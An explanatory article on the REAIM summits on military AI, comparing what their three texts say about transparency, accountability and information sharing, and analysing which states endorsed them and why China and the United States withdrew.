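# The REAIM summits on military AI: what their texts say about transparency and which states endorsed them

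## What are the REAIM summits, and what does a state do when it endorses one of their texts?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international conferences on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in 2023. Each of the three summits so far has produced a short text that states could endorse: the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026). None of these texts is legally binding. All three are relevant to transparency, which here means making information about military AI available to someone outside the unit that uses it.

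### Why the Netherlands and South Korea started a new series

Diplomats were already discussing military AI before 2023 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Those talks covered only lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The two governments that founded the REAIM summits wanted a broader discussion, according to the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025).

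Most military uses of AI fall outside the subject of autonomous weapons. The Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), lists uses in command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics in its opening lines. Software that recommends targets to an officer is harder to classify. If the officer approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous in the usual sense, even if the officer relies heavily on the recommendation, so a forum about autonomous weapons can easily overlook such software.

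The first REAIM summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews.nl in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The call to action issued two years later was broader in subject but much weaker in force. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister told delegates that their work differed from traditional arms control and was "much more about risk management".

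Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, objected to this wider subject because rules fit for killer robots are unlikely to suit logistics software, and a text covering both ends up broad and ambiguous. That criticism of the Call to Action seems right, though the same breadth and ambiguity also explain why so many governments could accept it.

### The summits so far

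| Place | Dates | Hosts | Attendance | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | About 2,000 people, from more than 80 countries | Call to Action (25 paragraphs) |
| Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom | More than 90 states | Blueprint for Action (20 paragraphs) |
| A Coruña | 4–5 February 2026 | Spain | 85 states | Pathways to Action (28 paragraphs) |
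| Nairobi (planned) | 14–15 April 2027 | Kenya | | |

The summits are part diplomatic meeting and part trade fair. The Dutch government's summit in The Hague included workshops, an academic forum, a student hub and a space where companies could show their products. Firms demonstrated robot dogs, and Amnesty International asked visitors to sign a petition against killer robots. The Seoul summit had a similar programme, with 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition by Korean companies in a hotel lobby, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The political business took place at a separate ministerial roundtable.

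Ministers, military officers, company staff, academics and campaigners attend the summits, and the organisers treat bringing these groups together as the summits' purpose. In the Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) calls itself a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative", but states have more influence than the other participants. Teeratanabodee noted that states alone drafted the Call to Action, even though it praises the involvement of companies and civil society groups.

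Russia, which had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year before the first summit, received no invitation to The Hague or Seoul. Its absence from the first two lists of endorsers therefore means something different from the absence of a government that attended but did not endorse the text.

Spain had first planned the third summit, held in A Coruña, for the second half of 2025. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu argued in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that states lost some momentum during the delay, and noted that the summit closed with no sign of a successor. Four months later, Kenya's Ministry of Defence announced in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) that Nairobi would hold the fourth summit, the first in Africa, on 7–8 April 2027. The organisers have since moved it to 14–15 April. Capital FM reported the new dates in *Kenya to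 host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026), and the ministry confirmed them in a release of 25 October 2026, *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*.

It is unclear whether the Nairobi summit will produce a fourth text. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) advised Kenya against making a new text the main aim. He would prefer working groups that write guidelines on specific issues, a permanent forum for companies, and more regional consultations.

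### What endorsement involves

The hosts circulate a text among governments before the summit and present the resulting text at the end. A government that agrees with it declares its support, and the hosts add the country's name to a list. Some governments do this on the day and others do it later. Dawn reported in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) that when the Seoul hosts announced the Blueprint, it was not yet clear how many of the 96 nations represented there were endorsing it.

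The list of endorsers stays open after a summit. Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsers of the Pathways to Action three weeks after A Coruña, and by early July Harjani counted 45. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as host, keeps its own register, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), as a paragraph of country names that begins "As of today". This informality is probably one reason published counts for the same text disagree. It also means that a state missing from the list shortly after a summit may be waiting on its ministry rather than refusing to endorse.

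The last paragraph of the Call to Action invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join (REAIM, 2023), so companies and universities, as well as states, could support it.

After endorsing a text, a state does not have to take any further steps. None of the three texts provides for ratification, reports to other endorsers, verification by inspectors or penalties. The Pathways to Action mentions incident reporting in paragraph 18, but as something for a state to set up at home, and no paragraph requires a government to pass the reports on.

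Newspapers often write that states "signed" these texts, which suggests a stronger legal commitment than the states made. After signing a multilateral treaty, a state normally seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then ratifies the treaty. Once in force, the treaty binds the state under international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, even a state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Some arms treaties also require verification. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must declare their stockpiles and admit inspectors from a standing organisation in The Hague.

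A state that endorses a REAIM text is not legally bound by it. A minister can usually endorse one without asking parliament, and a later government can ignore it without formally withdrawing. Endorsing one text also creates no duty to endorse the next. China did not endorse the 2024 text and the United States did not endorse the 2026 text, though each had endorsed an earlier one.

Some of the conduct described in the texts is already compulsory, because the laws of war bind armed forces whether or not their government has endorsed anything at a summit. For example, paragraph 16 of the Pathways to Action concerns legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to conduct such reviews of any new weapon. For those states, the endorsement is a public reminder of an existing duty. For most of the other conduct, including almost everything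 about sharing information with others, the endorsement is a state's only commitment.

Courthouse News observed in 2023 that the pledge fell short of the restrictions on other weapons. The case for endorsement rests on norms, the shared expectations that discourage some conduct even where no law forbids it. RSIS (2025) argued that a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, and that in the meantime much may depend on whether processes such as REAIM can entrench norms that deter bad behaviour. Harjani and Liu treat endorsement more modestly, as an indicator of how far states support limits on military AI.

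Treating an endorsement as a barometer is easier to defend than the norms argument. An endorsement is decent evidence of what a government is willing to be seen supporting, though it reveals little about what its armed forces do. The norms argument also requires a way to check compliance, because other governments can hold a state to an expectation only if they can tell when it falls short. In 2023, Teeratanabodee proposed filling this gap by having each endorser draw up a national plan and the next summit check progress, but the later texts contain no such check.

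Outsiders can learn a good deal about a tank or a missile from satellite photographs, but targeting software leaves much less to photograph. Without inspections, what others know about a state's military AI is therefore largely what that state chooses to disclose.

### Transparency to whom

A government's promise of transparency means little unless it says who will get the information. For example, if a government uses a program that scans drone footage and suggests buildings to strike, other states, the public and the government's own overseers would each want to know about it, and secrecy rules affect each of them differently.

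**Other states** want to know how far the army relies on the program and whether a person must approve each strike, partly to avoid misreading its behaviour in a crisis. Classification protects a real military interest here, because a rival that learned the program fails in snow, or mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, could exploit the weakness. Governments are therefore far more comfortable sharing policies than test results. Paragraph 23 of the Pathways to Action lists national policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review as things to exchange, "where consistent with national security". Each government decides for itself what meets that condition. It can also tell an ally in confidence what it would never tell a rival, and this counts as information sharing even if nothing is published.

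**The public**, including journalists, researchers and people living where the strikes fall, cannot receive information in confidence. Foreign intelligence services can read anything released publicly, so officials tend to tell the public less than they tell allies. Commercial secrecy is a second barrier, because private companies build much of the software. When REAIM encouraged these companies in 2023 to share good practices, it added reservations for national security and for "restrictions on commercial proprietary information".

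**A state's own overseers** are its commanders, auditors, courts and bodies such as parliamentary committees. They need the most detail, including error rates, test reports and the record of a particular strike. In principle, classification should not keep this from them, since a government can give an auditor a security clearance or let a judge hear evidence in private. In practice, it leaves fewer people who can judge the program, because they need both clearance and technical training. Courts can lose access altogether. In the United States, for instance, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to ask a judge to exclude evidence.

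An army that is open with one audience may not be open with another. It might keep meticulous records for its auditors and publish nothing, or publish a set of principles while its own inspectors cannot find out how the program chose its targets.

### Four terms that recur in the texts

Suppose the program recommends a building, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic.

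*Accountability* means that an identifiable person or state must answer for a decision made with AI. For example, an officer who approves a strike has to justify the approval to an investigator, the state has to answer for the strike, and neither can blame the software. The Pathways to Action places responsibility on states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms" (paragraph 10).

*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system produced an output and who acted on it. Investigators can use the stored records to find which version of the program was running, which images it processed, and when the officer pressed the button.

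*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can understand why the system produced that output. If the program highlights the parked vehicles that raised the clinic's score, the officer has a chance to notice that they are ambulances. Explainability can fail even when traceability is perfect, because a complete log may show that the program gave the clinic a high score without showing why.

A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step between states meant to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. Two rivals might explain to each other how they review AI-enabled weapons for legality, or one might invite the other's officers to visit a test centre. Both steps can take place in private, without the public learning anything from them.

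## What do the three texts say about transparency, information sharing and accountability?

The word "transparency" appears only once in the three texts, in paragraph 23 of the Pathways to Action. The Call to Action and the Blueprint for Action do not use the adjective "transparent" either. Counting words is a crude test, because governments can agree to share information without using that one, but the places where related words appear give a fair idea of what the drafters had in mind each year. The numbers in this table are paragraph numbers.

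| Word | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | none | none | 23 |
| Accountability, accountable | preamble, 6 | 9(c), 10 | 4, 10, 19, 20 |
| Traceability, trace | none | 9(f) | 11, 18 |
| Explainability, explain | none | 9(f) | 11, 14, 18 |
| Confidence-building | none | 11 | 23 |
| National security | 23 | none | 23(a), 23(c) |

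Accountability appears in the first text. Traceability and explainability first appear in the 2024 text, mainly as things a state's own personnel need. Transparency comes last, in the Pathways to Action, and in a narrow form. Paragraph 23 links it to confidence-building measures that should reduce "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". These are dangers between governments, so the intended audience is other states, and the paragraph does not mention the public.

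All three texts are also phrased as invitations. The Call to Action invites governments and others "to support the following", and the two later texts invite all stakeholders to do what the numbered paragraphs describe. The 2026 version adds "as applicable". So although paragraph 18 of the Pathways opens with a firm verb, "Maintain", that verb completes a sentence that begins "we invite".

### What states are to share with one another

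Five paragraphs of REAIM's Call to Action deal with sharing information. Paragraph 8 covers lessons learnt about reducing risk, and paragraph 9 covers the need for states, companies, academics and civil society to "collaborate and exchange information". Paragraph 14 is about states exchanging good practices to understand each other's "national frameworks and policies", and paragraph 18 repeats the point as part of building knowledge and capacity. Paragraph 23 covers companies and is the only one of the five that includes reservations for national security and commercial secrets.

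The companies got a security reservation and the states did not, probably because the states did not need one. A government chooses what to present as a "good practice", and an official can describe a lesson learnt without naming the system or operation it came from.

The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul, has less on the subject. Paragraph 11 encourages "the exchange of information and consultations on good practices and lessons learned", alongside legal review procedures and confidence-building measures. It also mentions "dissemination of case studies and other relevant documentation", which would be a more concrete kind of disclosure. However, that half of the paragraph is addressed to industry, academia, civil society and international organisations rather than states.

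Paragraph 23 of the Pathways is much more specific. Part (a) adds governance structures and methods of risk assessment to the policies, oversight arrangements and legal review methods mentioned earlier. Part (b) covers seminars, table-top exercises and the exchange of lessons learned, part (c) covers possible visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and part (d) covers crisis communication. A diplomat who wants to know how another country reviews AI-enabled weapons can now cite wording that covers the question. But part (a) is about methods and institutions, so a government could share everything listed there without disclosing which systems it uses, how often they fail or what happened when one failed.

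A state could also share nothing. If another government asks for its legal review method, the defence ministry can decline because the measures are "voluntary", or because sharing is not "appropriate" at the moment. It can also accept the principle but decide that this document is not "appropriate information", or that releasing it would not be "consistent with national security". The ministry applies all four tests itself and does not have to tell the other government which one the request failed. Visits are subject to further conditions, since states are only "exploring opportunities" for them "where feasible". A government that considered a crisis hotline and decided against it would still have done what part (d) describes.

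Governments will unavoidably have some discretion over what they share. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) pointed out that countries have no incentive to open military data sets to outside scrutiny, and different wording in the texts won't change that. But none of the three texts requires governments to give a reason for refusing, which would have been only a small burden.

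### Who answers for a decision, and what records exist

In paragraph 6 of the Call to Action, endorsers say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". The paragraph does not specify which humans, who could be the officer who approved a strike, the general who brought the software into service or the engineers who trained it. The preamble lists "the lack of clarity with regards to liability" among worldwide concerns, but the numbered paragraphs do not clarify who is liable.

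The Blueprint is more emphatic, stating in paragraph 9(c) that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". Paragraph 9(f) adds that relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs". This openness is internal, for people who work with the system.

"Trust" fits poorly with the other three verbs, because an officer who can explain and trace an output may find good reason to distrust it. Too much trust is also a known hazard. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, describes automation bias as users' tendency to accept a system's recommendations uncritically, even when other evidence contradicts them.

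In paragraph 10 of the Blueprint, states "commit" to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on developing measures such as "robust national oversight mechanisms" and "clear accountability frameworks". A state can meet this commitment by taking part in discussions, without adopting any of the measures.

The Pathways to Action is the first of the three to describe actual records and procedures:

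- Paragraph 10 holds states and individuals accountable for "both actions and omissions", and warns against "accountability gaps", in which nobody answers for a decision.
- Paragraph 18 covers audit trails and documentation across a system's life cycle, with mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them.
- Paragraph 19 covers operating procedures that secure accountability, through doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of the interface itself.
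- Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command. It also suggests that states consider digital forensics (recovering evidence from computer systems), after-action reviews and investigations.
- Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

The officer's job in paragraph 21 is to coordinate between government departments, promote responsible practice and handle international cooperation. Responsibility for an operation lies with the chain of command in paragraph 20, not with this officer.

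The wording gets weaker further down this list. States are to "maintain" audit trails and "adopt" procedures, but only to "consider" forensics and after-action reviews. This is unfortunate, because audit trails are of limited use if nobody has to examine them after a failure.

None of the three texts specifies who outside the state may see these records. Paragraph 18 gives "oversight" as one purpose of the audit trail without naming an overseer, and the words "parliament", "court" and "auditor" do not appear.

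### One mistaken strike under each text

Return to the mistaken strike on the clinic, and suppose that the state had endorsed one of the three texts.

| Text | What the state should record | What it should tell other states | What it should tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | No particular record; humans must remain accountable (6) | General lessons about reducing risk (8, 14, 18) | Nothing |
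| Blueprint for Action | No named record, though personnel should be able to trace and explain the output (9(f)) | Good practices and lessons learned (11) | Nothing |
| Pathways to Action | An audit trail and documentation, with incident reporting (18); possibly forensics and an after-action review (20) | If it chooses, its policies, review methods and lessons (23(a), 23(b)); possibly a crisis message (23(d)) | Nothing |

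Under the Call to Action alone, the defence ministry could discipline the officer without having kept any of the program's data. Its officials might report at a later conference that old satellite images had caused errors, but they would not need to mention the clinic.

The Blueprint implies some record-keeping, since nobody can trace an output that no longer exists. But if the system overwrote its images after a week, the ministry could point out that the text doesn't say how long to keep them, and that paragraph 9(f) says only what personnel "should be able" to do.

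The Pathways would make the biggest difference to the investigation. An audit trail like the one GC REAIM recommends would include the model's configuration, training data, software patches and outputs, and the points at which a human intervened. These details matter in law as well as in engineering. The commission explains that the state remains responsible even where an AI system influenced the decision, while a criminal case against an individual requires proof of that person's mental state. A log showing that the officer saw the ambulances, or that the screen never displayed them, could settle the question of mental state.

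Other governments would still learn little about this strike. The most likely exception is a strike close to a border, where a neighbour might mistake the error for a deliberate attack. If the two governments had already set up a crisis channel of the kind in paragraph 23(d), one could call the other and explain, though they could keep the explanation secret.

None of the three texts provides anything for the patients' families. The ministry is free to publish its findings, and domestic law might compel it to, but a government could endorse all three texts and follow every paragraph without ever disclosing that software had played a part.

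### How the Political Declaration compares

The United States' Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy already had stronger wording on publication. The United States presented it at the summit in The Hague, and a version with ten measures followed in November 2023. It is not legally binding either. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 endorsing states that month, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by the following March.

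Paragraph F of the Declaration calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Unlike the REAIM drafters, the Americans specified the audience. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the paragraph is not meant to suggest that anyone outside a state's defence establishment should be able to audit these things. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the Declaration, so their explanation is good evidence of what the drafters intended. On that reading, paragraph F does not entitle a parliamentary committee to carry out such an audit.

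The paragraph is also about how systems "are developed". It would cover the data used to train the program to recognise buildings, but it does not clearly cover the log from the afternoon when the program picked out the clinic. Paragraph 18 of the Pathways is broader because it covers the whole life cycle.

The Declaration goes further than any REAIM text in its closing commitments. Endorsing states "will" make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". The same words appear in the copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of policy documents. "Appropriate" again lets each government choose what to release, and the pledge has no deadline. It also would not oblige anyone to publish the facts of the clinic strike, since it concerns implementation in general.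 But a journalist could at least ask an endorsing government what it had released, and a reply of "nothing" would be hard to reconcile with the pledge. The REAIM texts provide no basis for a similar question.

### What the 2026 text took from the expert commission

The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), a chair and 17 commissioners supported by a larger group of advisers, published its report in September 2025, five months before the summit in A Coruña. It made five core recommendations:

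1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, in legally binding form, that humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility across a system's life cycle, with rigorous training and testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue open to all states, companies and civil society.
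5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

Harjani and Liu of RSIS compared this list with the Pathways and found that the list includes only the recommendations on law and ethics and on national policies. The omissions did not surprise them, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments hesitate to create new international bodies that they will have to fund.

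In paragraph 4 of the Pathways, the endorsers "take note" of the commission's report. In diplomatic usage, this phrase acknowledges a document without adopting it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which provides the commission's secretariat, presented the reference as proof of a "direct contribution" in *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Better evidence of the commission's influence is that paragraphs 18 and 20 include audit trails, incident reporting and after-action reviews, all of which it had recommended. But armed forces already knew such practices from older equipment, as the commission observed, so the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

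Most of the proposals that the drafters left out would have led states to share information with others. The commission wanted governments to "develop, adopt, and publish" national strategies and testing standards. The Call to Action invites states to develop strategies, and the Blueprint stresses the importance of establishing them, but neither includes the word "publish". The proposed expert network would have maintained a shared repository of AI incidents and run a cycle of self-assessment and peer review. The Pathways does not include the network, so it has neither the repository nor the review cycle.

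The commission also proposed a binding AI Incidents Agreement with "degrees of transparency on AI during peacetime". It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents. The 1972 agreement is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals, but perhaps less so for AI, because an error in a targeting program, unlike a near-collision at sea, may be visible only to the side that owns the program.

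The lack of a permanent dialogue matters because officials who meet every year can ask what became of last year's promises. The commission suggested starting with a yearly REAIM meeting and working groups on particular subjects, and eventually housing the dialogue in an existing secretariat or the United Nations. Paragraph 28 of the Pathways mentions "upcoming REAIM hosts", which suggests that more summits were expected, but the document sets no interval between them and creates no office to track progress in the meantime. The Political Declaration was ahead on this too, as its endorsers planned three working groups at a first plenary in March 2024.

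The United Nations may provide the permanent dialogue that the commission wanted and REAIM did not supply. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats recent UN discussions as a new forum on the subject, and ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported in October that the UN was launching its own initiative. It is unclear whether either will become such a dialogue.

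### Is the language too weak?

Critics have complained about the wording since the first summit. Harjani, writing for RSIS, found the Call to Action very broad, as Teeratanabodee did, and said the Blueprint lacked guidance on implementation, a supporting institution and any commitment of resources. Harjani concluded that without resources the Blueprint could not advance the governance of military AI. The Pathways partly addresses this complaint, since an army can set up audit trails and after-action reviews, but it still provides no money or institution.

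The usual defence of looser language is that it kept more governments involved. The Blueprint gives similar reasons. It notes that states are "at varying stages" of adopting military AI and have different security concerns (paragraph 14), and it favours a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" (paragraph 18). Harjani partly agreed, writing that regions and countries would need flexibility to decide what was practicable. The Blueprint's clause on human control of nuclear weapons may also have put China off, which would be an example of precise wording losing support.

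The numbers of endorsers only loosely fit the argument that more detailed texts attract fewer states. GC REAIM counted 58 states endorsing the Call to Action and 63 endorsing the Blueprint, while the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 for the Pathways. The Pathways is the most detailed of the three and has the fewest endorsers, but the Blueprint was more detailed than the Call to Action and gained support. The Pathways also has the most heavily qualified language on sharing information, yet fewer states endorsed it. Relations between Washington and Europe had also worsened by early 2026, so the wording may have had little to do with the drop.

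The reply is convincing for test results, incident logs and anything else a rival could exploit, because few governments would have endorsed a text that obliged them to hand those over. It is much less convincing for the absence of any pledge to the public, because 54 states had accepted one in the Political Declaration by March 2024. The REAIM drafters could have copied that sentence, including the word "appropriate", while asking very little of any state.

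## Which states endorsed each text, and why did China and then the United States stay out?

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but neither of the later texts. The United States endorsed the first two texts but not the third. Official statements explain little of this, so most published explanations are inferences, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

### How many states endorsed

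| Text | Countries attending | Endorsers at the close | Later counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | More than 80 | More than 60, in news reports | 57 on the official list |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | 96 | 61 | 63, according to GC REAIM |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | 85 | 35 | 40 by 26 February; 45 by July |

The Dutch government's list of states that endorsed the Hague text is better evidence than the figure of more than 60 in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, because the list includes every state's name. It is unclear where Reuters' higher number came from.

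For Seoul, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 61 endorsing states but did not name them. The Korea Herald article *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (Daum, 2024) names nine: France, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* adds Germany. These ten names are too few to compare Seoul's endorsers properly with those of the other two summits.

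According to a Reuters report by Waldersee (2026), *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 countries endorsed the A Coruña text. That is 41% of the countries attending, compared with 64% in Seoul. The share is still lower than Seoul's when the ten states that joined later are included.

Waldersee's report also wrongly describes the endorsers at both earlier summits as "excluding China but including the United States", an error readers may meet elsewhere. That description is true only of Seoul. China is on the Dutch list for 2023, and Reuters itself reported its endorsement at the time.

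### Who is on the lists

The Dutch list and the one kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs allow a comparison by name between 2023 and 2026.

| | States |
|---|---|
| On both lists (33) | Armenia, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom |
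| 2023 only (24) | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Estonia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Palestine, Poland, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, Tunisia, United States, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
| 2026 only (12) | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

The 24 states in the middle row did not withdraw from anything, and some may still endorse the Pathways.

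The largest regional drop is among Arab states. Eight were on the 2023 list, counting Palestine, and only Morocco is on the 2026 list. Eight NATO members are also missing from the 2026 list: the United States, Poland, the three Baltic states, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

Ukraine did not attend the first summit, but it endorsed the second and third texts, in 2024 and 2026, while using AI-enabled drones in a war. Pakistan also endorsed both texts. Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Pathways.

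Russia, India and Israel are on neither list. Israel took part in the Hague summit but did not endorse its text, which Ynet attributed to a fear of losing ground to its enemies. *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Israel did not back the Blueprint either. The article wrongly counts Russia among the participants who refused, though the hosts had not invited it.

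### What China said in 2024

China sent a delegation to Seoul and joined the ministerial roundtable. It was one of roughly 30 countries that attended without backing the Blueprint, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment (*China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

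The next day, 11 September, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about China's attendance. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned the Blueprint. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao pointed to the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which President Xi Jinping had put forward in October 2023. Mao said the delegation had presented China's principles, including a "prudent and responsible attitude" and support for multilateralism, and that China would "remain open and constructive".

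Chinese state media gave no reason for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused Reuters of hyping the story and reported that Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation, had called for risk assessment, personnel training and steps to avoid miscalculation. The Blueprint also covers much of this, so a general disagreement about responsible use is unlikely to explain the decision.

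### Was it the nuclear clause?

The Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions ...". Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says this language was the main reason for China's objection, but cites no source for the claim.

The timing fits, because China had endorsed the text at The Hague and Lee listed the clause among the details added since then. The White House had also disclosed earlier that China had refused to make a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

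On 16 November 2024, nine weeks after the Seoul summit, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China evidently had no objection to the principle at that point. The UN General Assembly later cited their affirmation in resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear command.

China could still have objected to the wording. Biden and Xi spoke about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform that decision. A country that wants software to sift radar data for incoming missiles could promise that a person will always decide whether to launch, but be reluctant to promise human control over every important step in the analysis. So the November statement weakens the nuclear explanation but doesn't rule it out.

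China's absence in 2026 is a stronger objection to the idea that the nuclear clause kept it out. The Pathways has no such clause, as RSIS noted, and China still stayed out. China may have had different reasons in different years, so the clause could still explain its earlier absence, but not the one in 2026.

China also does not look like the most reluctant nuclear power on this subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control over nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, although all three had endorsed the Blueprint's clause. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents, and China is not among them. RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution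 or abstained, so China must have abstained.

### Did China prefer the UN, or distrust the drafters?

China has repeatedly favored working through the United Nations. It recommended this at the first summit, according to Reuters. In April 2025 it sent the UN a paper on military AI, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which called for consensus through dialogue. In A Coruña the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, again backed a UN role and standards "based on broad consensus", according to a ministry summary translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

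In 2023, when China endorsed the first text, it already preferred to have military AI discussed at the UN, so that preference alone cannot explain why it refused to endorse the 2024 text. But by then a UN process had become more likely. At the Seoul summit, Kenya's defence minister announced that a group including the Netherlands and South Korea would take the first resolution on responsible military AI to the UN. This gave a government that preferred the UN less reason to support a text written elsewhere.

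RSIS rejects a similar explanation, that support fell in 2026 because the UN offered a rival platform. It calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves and meant them to complement the summits. This fairly describes the sponsors' intentions, but China could still have welcomed the resolutions as a substitute for the summits.

The remaining explanation is that China did not want to join texts drafted by U.S. allies. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, argued after the A Coruña summit that China saw the framework as a way to entrench Western technological dominance and considered "responsible use" too vague. The article, which Geopolitechs translated, is Jin's own analysis and not a government statement.

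This explanation fails in its simple form, because the Netherlands and South Korea are both US allies and China endorsed the text they produced in 2023. China also voted for the UN resolution they sponsored in 2024. States have more control over the drafting at the UN, where any member can demand a separate vote on a paragraph it dislikes. A state that still objects to the final text when a REAIM summit begins can only endorse it whole or not endorse it.

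China's behaviour is best explained by a concern over who settles the details. The Call to Action was so vague that endorsing it committed China to little. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in Seoul that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". As the texts became more specific, China had more reason to want them negotiated where it had a vote. The nuclear clause probably made it easier for China to refuse in 2024. This account of China's motives is inference, and a candid statement from Beijing could overturn it.

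### Why the United States stayed out in 2026

The American absence was a sharper change. According to Just Security, work under the Political Declaration, Washington's own initiative, stopped after the administration changed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn observed in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China both sent substantially smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul.

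Waldersee's report from A Coruña quotes no American official on the decision. The hosts' closing release, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), does not discuss it either.

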